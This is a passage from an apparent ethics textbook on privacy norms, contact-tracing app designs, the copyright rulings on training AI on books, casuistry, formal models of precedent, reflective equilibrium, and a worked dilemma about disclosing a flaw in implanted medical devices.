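|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient | Her husband tells the doctor behind her back | Doubtful, though the doctor may need to know before an operation |
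| Recipient | Her doctor | Her employer | No |
| Subject | The patient | Her neighbour, who also drinks | Usually not, since the doctor isn't treating him |
| Type of information | How much she drinks | How she votes | No, because it has nothing to do with her treatment |
| Terms of transfer | In confidence | On condition that the clinic may sell her answer | No |

Nissenbaum's approach explains why "it was already public" was a poor defence of the OkCupid release, which changed both who received the data and on what terms. People on a street expect others to see their faces, and perhaps expect a shop's camera to film them. They don't expect a machine to identify them by their faces so that the police can check them against a list. The Court of Appeal also refused to equate the facial recognition software with ordinary photographs or cameras, partly because it automatically processes sensitive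 data about large numbers of people.

The approach depends on norms, and norms can be bad. Within living memory, many doctors would tell a husband that his wife had cancer and hide it from her. Telling the wife broke the norm and was plainly better. Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt, but accepts a new flow of information if it better serves the values and purposes of the setting. A breach of the norms is therefore a contributory reason against a technology, and an overall verdict still requires asking what the technology achieves. The approach also helps less where no norms exist yet, as when people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else.

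### Two ways to trace contacts

In 2020, governments wanted apps that would warn people who had recently been near someone with COVID-19. The apps detected who was nearby in much the same way. Each phone sent out random-looking codes by Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and recorded the codes it received from other phones. The designs differed in what happened when a user tested positive.

In a decentralised design, such as the one Apple and Google supported, she uploaded the codes her own phone had sent. Every other phone downloaded these codes and checked whether it had received any of them. Because each phone did this check itself, the people who ran the server did not learn whom she had met.

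In a centralised contact-tracing app, such as France's, a user who tested positive uploaded the codes that her phone had received from others. The server could link each code to the phone it came from and so identify which phones to alert. The people who ran the server could also learn who had been near whom. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient had changed, because information about a person's meetings reached a government office instead of staying on the phones of the people who had met.

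Centralised systems had the advantage of letting health officials study how the virus spread, adjust the rules for sending a warning and look for fake reports. With the decentralised design, a technically skilled neighbour could record when his phone received each code and later work out which of his acquaintances was infected. Choosing between the designs meant weighing the risk from such a neighbour against the risk from the state.

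Britain tried both designs, starting with a centralised app that the health service tested on the Isle of Wight in May 2020. The government abandoned it in June, largely because it detected only about 4% of nearby iPhones. A decentralised app followed in England and Wales in September. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that it had prevented between about 284,000 and 594,000 infections by the end of 2020, depending on the method of calculation. If the less intrusive design works, a government needs a strong reason to choose the more intrusive one. In human rights cases, British judges similarly consider whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough.

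Singapore's contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, shows why an app's design can protect people better than a promise about how their data will be used. Ministers had assured the public that only contact tracers would use the data. In January 2021 the government admitted that police could obtain it for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then restricted this to serious crimes. Catching a murderer is a good purpose, and many people might have agreed to it beforehand, but they had joined on different terms. If the app had been decentralised, police who seized a phone would have found a list of codes, with no central record of whose they were.

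### Training AI on books

How people obtain information can matter as much as what they do with it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, needed enormous amounts of text to train its models. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes two ways the company collected books. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries, although one of its founders knew the copies were unauthorised. From 2024 it bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It planned to keep everything "forever", including books it decided not to use for training.

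Three authors sued. American copyright law allows some copying without permission, known as fair use. Judges decide whether copying is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the work. Judge William Alsup applied these tests separately to each thing that Anthropic had done, and in June 2025 reached three conclusions:

- **Training:** This was fair use, because Anthropic used the books to make something very different from them, and the authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their work.
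- **Scanning the purchased books:** This was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for and did not go to anyone outside the company.
- **Keeping a library of pirated books:** This was not fair use, because Anthropic had taken for nothing what it could have bought.

Anthropic had argued that the piracy was justified because it served the training. Alsup replied that an exciting product does not excuse every step towards it, any more than a research purpose excuses stealing a textbook. He doubted that anyone could ever justify pirating a book that was available to buy. That is close to a blanket verdict, but he did not base his decision on it, because Anthropic had kept pirated books that it never meant to train on.

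The piracy claims were due to go to trial, but Anthropic settled them for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. The judge rejected objections that the amount was too low, as Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports.

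Later courts have reached different verdicts on training. Two days after Alsup, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but only because the plaintiffs presented little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He thought that in many cases such evidence would make the training unlawful. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used the publisher Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a competing legal search tool. It was the first American appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use, and it called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

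The judges stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, meaning AI that writes new text. Lawyers nevertheless expect others to test how far the judges' reasoning reaches, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues on behalf of copyright owners that makers of generative AI have reason to fear the decision. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a group that favours wider access to authors' work, calls the decision a disservice to fair use. In a pending case against OpenAI in New York, a brief from the Copyright Alliance (2026) asks the court to count the knowing use of pirated sources heavily against the company.

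Alsup decided what copyright law allows, and a lawful act can still be wrong. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would produce a great many books competing with the authors' own, but compared this to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also creates competitors. Chhabria thought this a poor comparison because no schoolchild can write countless competing books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He seems right that scale matters morally. We let people learn freely from books partly because each reader can do only so much with what she learns. Society has never had to decide whether to give the same freedom to a machine that has read millions of books.

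Training AI models on books without permission is not necessarily wrong. If the models help people to learn, write and do research, the benefit may be very large, while any single book contributes almost nothing to it. If companies had to negotiate with every author, only the richest might be able to build such models. But these are better reasons to allow the training than to pay authors nothing for it. A small general levy, for instance, could fund payments to authors as a group without giving any of them a veto.

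The settlement leaves this question open because it compensates authors for piracy, not for training. An author whose book Anthropic pirated and never used may receive a share of $3,000. An author whose novel Anthropic bought second-hand, scanned and used to train Claude receives nothing, even from the purchase, since the money went to the bookseller. If authors deserve payment because their writing made the models better, this result is backwards.

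## How does a judgement about one case carry over to another?

Judge Alsup used an undisputed case to settle a disputed one when he compared training an AI model on books to teaching schoolchildren to write. Judge Chhabria answered by pointing out a difference between the two activities. Casuistry is moral reasoning of the same kind, which compares a new case with settled ones instead of deducing an answer from a theory. A paradigm case is a settled case so clear that people can judge other cases by their likeness to it.

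The best-known casuists were Catholic theologians, who wrote about difficult cases to help priests decide how serious a sin was and what penance it deserved. Some of their arguments concerned the Church's ban on usury, which then meant charging anything for a loan. An investor was allowed to put money into a merchant's venture and take a share of the profit, because he also risked a loss. He could also pay someone to insure him against that loss, or sell an uncertain future profit for a smaller fixed sum. Some sixteenth-century theologians concluded that he could do all three at once with the same merchant, which gave him about 5% a year at no risk. This was in effect a loan at interest, and Pope Sixtus V condemned it in 1586.

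Reasoning like this gave casuistry a bad name, especially after Blaise Pascal ridiculed lax casuists in the 1650s. The American ethicist Albert Jonsen and the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin tried to rescue it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They defined it as a way of reaching expert opinions about moral obligations by using paradigms and analogies. Tallmon's *Casuistry* (2001) quotes them as saying that the resulting rules are "general but not universal or invariable", and hold with certainty only in typical conditions, which makes them hedged principles. According to *Getting Down to Cases*, a chapter on their method, the medieval casuists applied religious precepts to particular situations, whereas Jonsen and Toulmin gave priority to the cases.

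### Agreement about cases, disagreement about principles

Jonsen and Toulmin became interested in casuistry while working for the American national commission that wrote the Belmont Report, Jonsen as one of its eleven members and Toulmin on its staff. Five members were scientists, and the rest included lawyers and theologians. Observers expected endless quarrels, but Toulmin (1982) recalled in *Equity and Principles* that the members nearly always came close to agreement, even on detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones.

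Research on children shows how such a comparison can lead to rules. It is easy to accept weighing a healthy child for a study if a parent agrees, and easy to reject giving her a dangerous drug that cannot help her. American rules that followed the commission's work cover studies that fall between these two. Researchers may expose a child to slightly more than minimal risk without benefit to her only if they are likely to learn something vital about a condition she has. If the risk is greater, either the child must stand to benefit or the government must approve the study after consulting a panel of experts.

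The commissioners agreed on their recommendations but, in Toulmin's words, "could not agree why they agreed". To justify them, Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones. Toulmin concluded that the principles had not made the recommendations any more secure, because the commissioners were surer of their verdicts on particular cases, such as consent for research on five-year-olds, than of any principle behind them. He suspected that people mainly use principles to connect their moral judgements with their other beliefs.

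That conclusion doesn't quite follow. A pedestrian may be much surer that a bridge will hold than of any theory in engineering, even though engineering explains why it holds. The commissioners may also have relied on principles they shared but described differently. For example, Catholics and humanists both think it wrong to use a child merely as a tool for other people's benefit.

The record can also be read in more than one way. The commission published its reports on fetuses, prisoners and children before the Belmont Report, which fits Toulmin's account, in which cases came first. But the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who drafted much of the Belmont Report, writes in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* that the commission struggled with principles from 1974 to 1978, because Congress had told it to identify them. Brock likewise treats the Belmont principles as part of the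 commission's defence of its recommendations.

In *Principles, First or Last?*, a review of Jonsen and Toulmin's book, Gaffney made the more basic objection that they seemed certain the commissioners' consensus was correct but gave readers no reason to share their confidence. The eleven commissioners worked together for four years and may have agreed because they had grown used to one another. Still, agreement between people who start from different outlooks is some evidence that they are right. It would be stronger evidence if the commissioners had reached their verdicts separately, just as a story is more believable when witnesses who have never met tell it.

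### Jonsen's three steps

Jonsen later described how a casuist should work, using three terms from the sciences: morphology, taxonomy and kinetics. A case from 1988 illustrates them. An American medical journal published an anonymous essay by a young hospital doctor. A nurse had called the doctor in the middle of the night to see Debbie, a 20-year-old who was dying of ovarian cancer and had hardly eaten or slept for two days. The doctor had never met her. Debbie said, "Let's get this over with." The doctor injected enough morphine to stop her breathing, and she died within minutes.

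Morphology is the study of a case's structure, meaning its circumstances and maxims. A maxim here is a short, rule-like saying that gives the case its moral character, such as "relieve suffering", "respect the patient's wishes" or "do not kill". Kant used the word differently. To find which maxims conflict, Jonsen asked about four topics in every medical case: the patient's medical condition and treatment, her preferences, her quality of life, and the wider context, such as family and cost.

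Each topic leads to further questions. Tallmon explains that asking what a patient wants leads to asking whether she understands her situation and whether anyone is pressuring her. In Debbie's case, these questions expose the weakest point in the doctor's defence, which is that the doctor did not ask what she meant by "Let's get this over with." She may have been asking to die, but she may also have been asking for an injection that would let her sleep.

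Taxonomy means arranging similar cases in a line that starts from a paradigm. Jonsen's example was ending life support. Nobody has to go on treating a patient whose brain has died, because she is dead. The next case is a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who is alive but shows no awareness, followed by a patient with reduced mental capacity. People agree about the paradigm and disagree more about cases further from it. A new case's place in the line determines its provisional verdict.

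Kinetics concerns how a verdict moves from one case to another. Jonsen compared a paradigm to a billiard ball setting another in motion. A paradigm's force weakens as circumstances change, and enough changes can reverse the verdict. Suppose that Debbie had asked to die many times over several weeks, that the doctor had treated her for years, and that a second doctor had confirmed that nothing else would relieve her. Her case would resemble that of Diane, a cancer patient who asked her doctor, Timothy Quill, for help with suicide. In *Principles and Particularity*, Arras uses Quill's account of her to show how much a full history matters. People who oppose all assisted dying would still condemn what Quill did, but they could no longer object that the doctor might have misunderstood.

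A disputed case can also become a paradigm. In 1976 the parents of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state, won a court ruling in New Jersey that allowed them to have her ventilator switched off. Nancy Cruzan's parents later fought a similar case over a feeding tube. Arras, a philosopher who worked in a hospital, reports that his colleagues came to describe new patients by comparing them with earlier ones, as in "a Cruzan-type case" with antibiotics instead of a feeding tube.

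Arras applies the method to a hypothetical study of why people with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat. The patients can't give informed consent. The paradigm of wrongful research without consent is the Nazi doctors' experiments, in which they froze prisoners in icy water to study hypothermia. The two cases differ in almost every other way. The nursing home would film patients at meals, with their families' consent and a committee overseeing the study, whereas the Nazis used captives in a death camp and often killed them. Arras suggests that the study may be so far from the paradigm that it is acceptable without the patients' consent.

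The fact that a study differs greatly from a paradigm of wrongdoing is weaker evidence that it is acceptable than this suggests. The hepatitis experiments on children at Willowbrook were also very different from the Nazi experiments, but they were wrong for other reasons. To defend the nursing home study, we also need to show that it resembles something acceptable, such as the filming that the home might do anyway to improve its care.

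### A formal model of precedent

Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries have to follow earlier decisions or explain how the new case differs. John Horty's *The Logic of Precedent* (2025) presents a formal model of this practice and illustrates it with two parents, Jo and Jack, who respect each other's decisions. Jo lets Emma, who hasn't finished her dinner, stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next day her brother Max, who is twelve and hasn't finished his dinner either, asks Jack if he can stay up too. Jack refuses because Max has not done his homework. Emma had done hers, so Jo never had to decide whether a child's age outweighs unfinished homework, and Jack has not contradicted her. If Max had done his homework, Jack would have had to let him stay up.

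Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out the definitions, which amount to the following:

1. A factor is a fact that favours one side. A case's facts are a set of factors, usually with some on each side.
2. A decided case consists of its factors, its outcome, and the reason for the outcome, which is one or more of the factors on the winning side.
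3. That reason, and any larger set of winning-side factors that includes it, now outranks every set of losing-side factors present in the case.
4. A new decision is permissible if it does not make two sets of factors each outrank the other. If only one outcome passes this test, the new case requires it.

Suppose an ethics committee is reviewing a study in which an observer secretly records how often nurses clean their hands. The nurses would wash more often if they knew they were being watched, and the findings could prevent deadly infections. The hospital will also use the results to train new staff. But the nurses have not consented, and the notes include their names. The committee approves the study because secrecy is necessary and the findings could protect people, and it doesn't mention the training.

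The same committee then receives two new proposals. In one, a researcher would sit by a swimming pool and secretly count how often lifeguards look at their phones, without recording who they are. In the other, a researcher would pretend to be an alcoholic and join a support group, to find out whether its leaders tell heavy drinkers to stop suddenly, which can kill them.

| Study | For approval | Against approval | Result |
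|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Secrecy necessary; protects people; helps training | No consent; names recorded | Approved, because secrecy is necessary and the findings protect people |
| Lifeguards | Secrecy necessary; protects people | No consent | Approval required |
| Support group | Secrecy necessary; protects people | No consent; lies to win trust | Open |

Writing "<" for "ranks below", the decision about the nurses established that:

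{no consent, names recorded} < {secrecy necessary, protects people}

Each of the two losing factors also ranks below the winning reason on its own. If the committee rejected the lifeguard study, the only reason it could give would be the lack of consent, so it would be deciding that:

{secrecy necessary, protects people} < {no consent}

This contradicts the earlier ranking, so the committee must approve.

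The support group is different because the researcher would lie to win people's trust, and no earlier decision covers a lie of that kind. If the committee rejects the study because of the lie, it decides that {secrecy necessary, protects people} < {lies to win trust}. If it approves the study, it ranks the lie lower. Either decision would be consistent with the earlier ones, but rejecting the study for lack of consent alone would not be. Whichever outcome the committee chooses will restrict its later decisions.

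The result model, a rival version, does not use the committee's stated reason. According to *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), a new case must follow an old one under this model only if it has at least the same factors in favour of the outcome and no additional factors against it. The lifeguard study has no training benefit, so the committee could reject it under this model. That seems to leave out useful information, because the committee had explained that the other two benefits were enough.

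A committee that dislikes the result could try to reinterpret its earlier decision, saying that the training was also necessary for its approval of the study of nurses. Judges sometimes do this, but Mullins shows that if they always could, their stated reasons would no longer bind anyone and Horty's model would become equivalent to the result model. He suggests treating reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling, which therefore needs a stronger justification than pointing out a difference in the new case.

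The model shows what consistency requires, but people make most of the moral judgements before the calculation starts, when they list the factors. Someone who thinks a lifeguard's half-hour under observation is less of an intrusion than a nurse's whole week will want a factor for duration. As Schauer observes in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, the maxim that we should treat like cases alike is almost empty until we have some standard of likeness. If the committee was wrong about the nurses, the model will carry that mistake over to the lifeguards.

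### Objections to casuistry

In 1999 the bioethicist Carson Strong listed five objections to casuistry and argued that none of them defeats it if casuists compare each case with at least two paradigms. One objection is that people in modern societies don't share enough values for the method to work. Toulmin's history of Roman law lends this some support. He describes how early Rome's judges could decide disputes without citing rules, because the city was small and its people shared a tradition and trusted the judges. Rules became important as Rome grew and acquired foreign subjects. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* argues that attention to cases is unlikely to produce agreement unless people agree on what goods are at stake.

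Casuists can reply that people need to share only some paradigms, not a whole outlook, as the commissioners did. Almost everyone, whatever their religion, thinks the Nazi experiments were wrong. This reply works where people share paradigms, as in much of research ethics. It fails where one person's paradigm of murder is another's paradigm of a private medical decision.

Abortion is the obvious example, and it lies behind the objection that casuistry can't produce consensus on controversial questions. Toulmin blamed the deadlock on principles, because activists set an embryo's unqualified right to life against a woman's unqualified right to choose. He preferred the approach of Thomas Aquinas, who thought that the moral balance changes during pregnancy. But anyone who believes that an embryo has the same moral standing as a child will deny that early and late abortions differ in the way Toulmin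 assumes, so comparing them won't change her mind. The comparison may still show the two sides where they disagree. No rival method has produced a consensus on abortion either, so the objection is hardly a reason to prefer a different method.

Critics also say that casuists can't examine their intuitions critically, but comparing cases does test intuitions to some extent. Someone who would let a patient refuse a ventilator but not a feeding tube has to find a difference between them that matters or change one of her verdicts. The test fails if a prejudice affects every case being compared. A Victorian who compared a husband's authority over his wife with a father's authority over his child would have found them much alike and thought both proper. Beauchamp warns that casuists have no clear way to stop a bad analogy from shaping a whole line of cases. Strong's advice to use more than one paradigm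 helps only if someone thinks of a paradigm that the prejudice doesn't affect, such as one adult's authority over another.

The choice of paradigm can also decide the answer. The study looks acceptable if we compare the researcher in the support group with a food inspector who eats at a restaurant without saying who he is, but it looks like a betrayal if we compare him with a reporter who dresses as a priest to hear confessions. A casuist who uses a single paradigm, as Jonsen did, has no good answer to this. If we use both, we can ask which one the study resembles in the respects that matter. The researcher wants to protect people from danger, as the inspector does, but he uses the reporter's method, since people tell him secrets because they believe he is one of them. He might do better to pose as a new member only long enough to hear the leaders' advice, and to leave before anyone confides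 in him.

The remaining objection, that casuists can't explain the grounds of their conclusions, seems false, since the comparison with the inspector and the reporter gives a reason for each verdict. But the claim that it is worse to deceive people who are confiding in you is general and applies to other cases, so the casuist seems to be using principles after all.

### Can cases do without principles?

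Arras develops this point against the more radical casuists, who think that principles only summarise verdicts people have reached. A casuist needs some standard for which features matter in order to place a case in one line rather than another. The nursing home study was done without its subjects' consent, like the Nazi experiments, but it also filmed people eating, like a birthday video. The facts alone don't settle which resemblance matters. Arras mocks the idea that people can grasp the moral essence of a case by "immaculate perception", without general ideas.

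Beauchamp makes a similar point using the example of a person who will die without someone else's bone marrow. The facts of the case, however many there are, do not imply that the other person ought to donate unless we add a value, such as that people ought to help others survive in this way.

Particularists would answer that we can notice a relevant feature without a principle, and Dancy's default reasons would give a casuist a starting point. *On the Intersection of Casuistry and Particularism* (2000) finds that casuists can err either by making moral knowledge too rigid and systematic or by treating moral deliberation as little more than perception.

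Arras doesn't conclude that casuists should give up. He thinks a principle can grow out of cases and still guide people in later ones. Doctors may have learned the value of confidentiality from particular betrayals, for example, but the principle now gives a new doctor a reason to keep patients' secrets before she has betrayed anyone. Gaffney adds that people most need principles for large social questions, which nobody can sort into sets of closely similar cases. A minister who must divide a health budget between cancer drugs and clean water has few paradigm cases to follow.

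### Letting cases and principles correct each other

If principles depend on cases and cases on principles, we can revise either in light of the other. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started with considered judgements, the moral judgements we trust most and make when we are calm, well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. One example is the judgement that slavery is wrong. We then look for principles that fit these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we change whichever we have less reason to trust, and we continue until our principles and judgements support each other.

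A judgement about a particular case can show that a principle needs correcting. The first principle of the 1947 Nuremberg Code makes the subject's voluntary consent absolutely essential. Taken literally, that would forbid every study of small children, the British trial of adrenaline for patients whose hearts had stopped, and Arras's study of why people with dementia stop eating. Most people are surer that some of these studies are right than that the rule has no exceptions, so they can amend it to require consent from everyone able to give it and other protections for those who can't. The amended rule still prohibits the Nazi experiments that prompted the Code.

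A principle can also correct a verdict about cases. Beauchamp quotes the English physician Thomas Percival, who wrote in 1803 that a patient's right to the truth is "suspended, and even annihilated" if the truth might kill him. In a survey published in 1961, about 90% of the American doctors who answered preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar survey in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. Better treatments explain part of the change, since they gave doctors less reason to dread the conversation. But the principle that adults may make decisions about their own lives also gave doctors a reason to reconsider what had seemed obvious when they treated particular patients.

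People sometimes make a principle more specific without abandoning it. For example, Beauchamp suggests specifying that a doctor who also does research may enrol her own patients in her research only if she tells them about her double role. Arras doubts that specifying principles avoids the difficulty of weighing them, because someone still has to judge which qualifications to add.

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that making beliefs fit together doesn't make them true. A slaveholder might make his judgements and principles fit together by deciding that enslaved people lack full moral standing. Rawls's conditions rule out some of these judgements, since a slaveholder stands to gain a lot from his answer, but they don't rule out sincere prejudice in someone with nothing at stake. Norman Daniels argued in the same year for a wider equilibrium that also includes background theories,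 such as theories of what persons are and how moral rules work in society. The slaveholder would then have to defend his claims about the people he enslaved, and those claims were false.

People who make all these beliefs fit together may still reach different equilibria. Two careful people may begin with different considered judgements about whether an animal's life matters as much as a human's and never agree, though they will at least know which judgement divides them.

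Reflective equilibrium also differs from precedent in how it handles mistakes. A court may have to follow an earlier decision it thinks is wrong, because people have relied on it or because a higher court made it. An ethics committee has some reason to be consistent too, since researchers deserve equal treatment. But if its members come to believe they were wrong to let the observer record the nurses' names, they have no moral reason to repeat the mistake in the next study, and they may owe the nurses an apology.

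## What steps lead to a verdict in a new case?

Someone who has to decide a new case can't wait until all her principles and judgements fit together. Unless a flat rule should settle the matter at once, she can work through seven steps:

1. Describe the act in full.
2. List everyone it affects and everything else she could do.
3. State the reasons on each side.
4. Make any principle that conflicts with another more precise.
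5. Weigh the reasons that still conflict.
6. Change one detail at a time to find out what the verdict depends on.
7. State the verdict with its conditions.

The description and the list come first because mistakes in them are hard to notice later. If someone is left off the list, their interests won't be weighed. Stating the reasons before weighing them also makes it harder to argue backwards from a preferred verdict. Kohno and colleagues warn that in some dilemmas people can choose an answer and then find a moral theory to justify it, so they encourage researchers to write down any interest they have in the result.

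One of their invented dilemmas, Scenario A, shows how the steps work. A company made the only device of its kind, a wireless implant that lengthens a patient's life by ten years on average. The company has gone bankrupt, but about 85,000 people in the United States have the device, and doctors are still implanting the remaining stock. Researchers then discover a software flaw that could let an attacker seriously harm patients, and with the company gone, nobody can repair it. The researchers also know, as nobody could in real life, that no one will ever exploit the flaw, even if they publish it. Other device makers would learn nothing new from it. The researchers must decide whether to tell patients.

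### Describing the act and finding the alternatives

Describing the case as "hiding a dangerous flaw from patients" leaves out that nobody will ever use the flaw, while "sparing patients a groundless fear" leaves out that they never asked to be spared. A full description includes both facts, along with what the flaw could do, whether anyone can repair it, and what patients could do if they knew.

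Computing researchers have a standard guide for the list of people, *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which came up in the dispute over the Linux study. The US Department of Homeland Security set up a group to write it in response to ethical failures by computer security researchers, according to *Four principles*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*. The report kept the three Belmont principles and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest, under which researchers should check the law, be open about their methods and answer for what they do.

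The Menlo Report's larger change concerns whom to protect. Computing research can harm people who are not its subjects, for example through medical devices in their bodies, so the report tells researchers to identify everyone with a stake before they apply any principle. Its list includes criminals, who also read published research, although their interests don't count in favour of publishing anything.

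In Scenario A, the list includes patients who have the device, patients about to receive it, their families and their doctors. The case for telling patients who don't have it yet is stronger, because they are about to consent to an operation, while those who already have the device could only have it removed.

The scenario allows the researchers only two options, telling everyone or telling no one, because word would spread from any large group of doctors. Real researchers could also report the flaw to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. A doctor could also ask each patient how much she wants to know. Zeitler and Kramer (2021), in *What Should Cardiac Patients Know About Device Cybersecurity Prior to Implantation?*, note that patients differ in what they need or want to hear about such risks.

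### The reasons on each side

Kohno and his colleagues give two answers. Consequentialists, who judge an act by its results, would not tell patients. If told, some patients would have the device removed or refuse to have it implanted, and others would keep it and live in fear. If only 1% of the 85,000 American patients gave it up, those 850 people could lose up to 10 years of life each, or 8,500 years in total. Nobody's health would benefit, since the scenario stipulates that no attack will ever happen. It also stipulates that most patients would have preferred not to know.

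On a duty-based view, the researchers should tell the patients about the flaw, even though most of them would rather not know. Patients have a right to make informed decisions about their own bodies, and hiding the flaw violates that right.

Kohno and his colleagues deliberately used strict versions of both theories and set aside duties that other duties can outweigh. If we instead treat the harm and the right to know as contributory reasons, as Ross would, neither settles the case by itself.

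### Making a principle more precise

Some conflicts arise only because a principle is vague. In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed resolving conflicts by specification, which means making a norm more precise. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out Richardson's conditions, which amount to the following:

- Anyone who fully satisfies the new norm also satisfies the old one.
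- The new norm adds substance, such as when, how, by whom or to whom to do something. It isn't just the old norm with an exception.
- The additions are relevant to the old norm.

For example, "respect patients' autonomy" can be specified as "respect patients' autonomy by following the instructions they left, once they can no longer decide for themselves". But "respect patients' autonomy unless the truth would upset them" is not a specification, because it only gives people permission to break the original norm.

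In Scenario A, we might specify the duty of informed consent as a duty to tell patients about every risk, and about anything others will do to their bodies, that could reasonably affect their decision. The second part is needed because a patient should know if students will practise examinations on her while she is unconscious, even if that is perfectly safe. The flaw is not a risk, since nobody will exploit it, and it is not something anyone will do to her. The researchers can therefore stay silent without violating the duty, and the conflict disappears.

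Someone else could specify the duty as telling patients about every known defect in a device inside their bodies, and the researchers would then have to disclose the defect. Both versions seem to meet Richardson's conditions, so we can't use those conditions to choose between them. Critics such as Robert Veatch suspect that specification depends on a hidden ranking of the principles. Someone who fears needless deaths will write the first version and someone who fears secrecy will write the second, and each may have already decided which principle should take priority.

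Beauchamp answers that we should accept the specification that fits best with our other norms and considered judgements. This test favours the first version, because the second would require a surgeon to tell a patient that the maker had misprinted the serial number on her pacemaker, which hardly anyone would demand.

A supporter of telling patients has a better objection. The consequentialists want to hide the flaw because the news would change many patients' decisions, so, the supporter argues, the researchers can't call it irrelevant. The doctors who hid cancer diagnoses in 1961 could have reasoned the same way. But a fact can change people's decisions without being a good reason to change them. A hospital doesn't have to announce that its operating theatre used to be number 13, even if some patients would refuse to enter it. However, neither the hospital nor the researchers may lie to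 a patient who asks.

Furlan also objects that a specified norm cannot both stay true to the original and change its content. That seems too strong, since "be home by nine" is faithful to "be home early" and still adds something. But he does point to a real danger, which is that a precise norm may leave out some of what the vague one protected without anyone defending the loss. Here, the loss would be protection for a patient's wish to know about her own device simply because it is hers.

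### Weighing the reasons that still conflict

If we think that wish deserves some weight, we have to balance it against the harm of telling. Richardson criticized balancing by intuition for "its arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding", much as Rawls criticized views like Ross's.

Beauchamp replies, much as Ross did, that nobody can avoid such judgements, and adds that a judgement isn't arbitrary while it stays within what the principles demand. This is too generous by itself, because researchers who tell patients and researchers who don't can both point to a recognised principle. Later editions of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the textbook Beauchamp wrote with James Childress, ask for more. Someone who lets one principle override another must meet six conditions:

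1. She can give better reasons for following the overriding principle than for following the other.
2. Her aim has a realistic chance of success.
3. No morally better alternative is available.
4. She infringes the other principle as little as her aim allows.
5. She keeps the bad effects of doing so to a minimum.
6. She treats everyone involved impartially.

Critics can fairly object that the first condition leaves the whole problem unsolved, since someone still has to judge which reasons are better. Outsiders can check the other five conditions more easily, and these can rule out a bad decision even when nobody can prove which decision is best.

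In Scenario A, silence can meet these conditions. It would prevent needless removals, and the scenario rules out any alternative. Staying silent infringes the patients' right less than lying would. To be impartial, each researcher should ask whether she would accept the same silence if the device were in her own chest. In real life, silence would usually fail the third condition, because the researchers could go to the FDA.

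### Changing the details

If attacks are possible, the flaw is a real risk, so even the narrower norm of consent gives patients a claim to hear about it. But publishing it may help attackers, and Kohno and his colleagues point out that a duty-based view must then consider the rights of the additional victims. Suppose each patient has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being attacked if the flaw stays secret and a 1 in 10,000 chance if the researchers publish it. Among 85,000 patients, publishing then raises the expected number of victims from 0.85 to 8.5. If attackers already know about the flaw, publishing it adds much less danger and may help patients protect themselves.

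Even so, most patients should probably keep the device. Suppose a patient would live 10 more years without it and 20 with it, and an attack would kill her at once. If the chance of an attack is p, keeping the device gives her an expected 20 × (1 − p) years, which is more than 10 if p is less than one half. But she may care about more than the length of her life, and once the risk is real she has a strong claim to decide for herself.

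Telling patients may also not do much harm. In *Beyond Clinical Risk*, Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026) asked 2,666 Americans to imagine that they needed a pacemaker. They could choose one connected to the internet, which promised better care, or an unconnected one, which was safer from hackers. The researchers then told everyone to suppose that they had the connected model and that someone had found a flaw in it. People seldom departed from their first preference, and more detailed notices made them more confident in the device's security. The participants were only imagining a pacemaker, and they could switch off its connection but not give up the implant. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that patients would panic. If very few would give up the device, the main argument for not telling them is much weaker.

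The answer also changes if someone can repair the flaw. Kohno and his colleagues explore this in a second set of scenarios, about an unnamed company's product. A repair takes six months. Attackers will discover the flaw on their own in a year, but need only three months if the researchers publish it. The table shows how long users would be exposed to attack.

| What the company does | Researchers tell the company first | Researchers tell the public first |
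|---|---|---|
| Starts a repair as soon as it hears | Not at all (repair ready in month 6, attacks from month 12) | 3 months (attacks from month 3, repair in month 6) |
| Sues the researchers and starts a repair only once the flaw is public | 6 months (attacks from month 12, repair in month 18) | 3 months (attacks from month 3, repair in month 6) |

Telling the company first is plainly right in the first row, and telling the public first protects users better in the second. Researchers often don't know which row fits their case or when attackers will appear. The Menlo Report similarly treats the benefit of disclosure as dependent on timing, because criminals may exploit a flaw faster than others can fix it.

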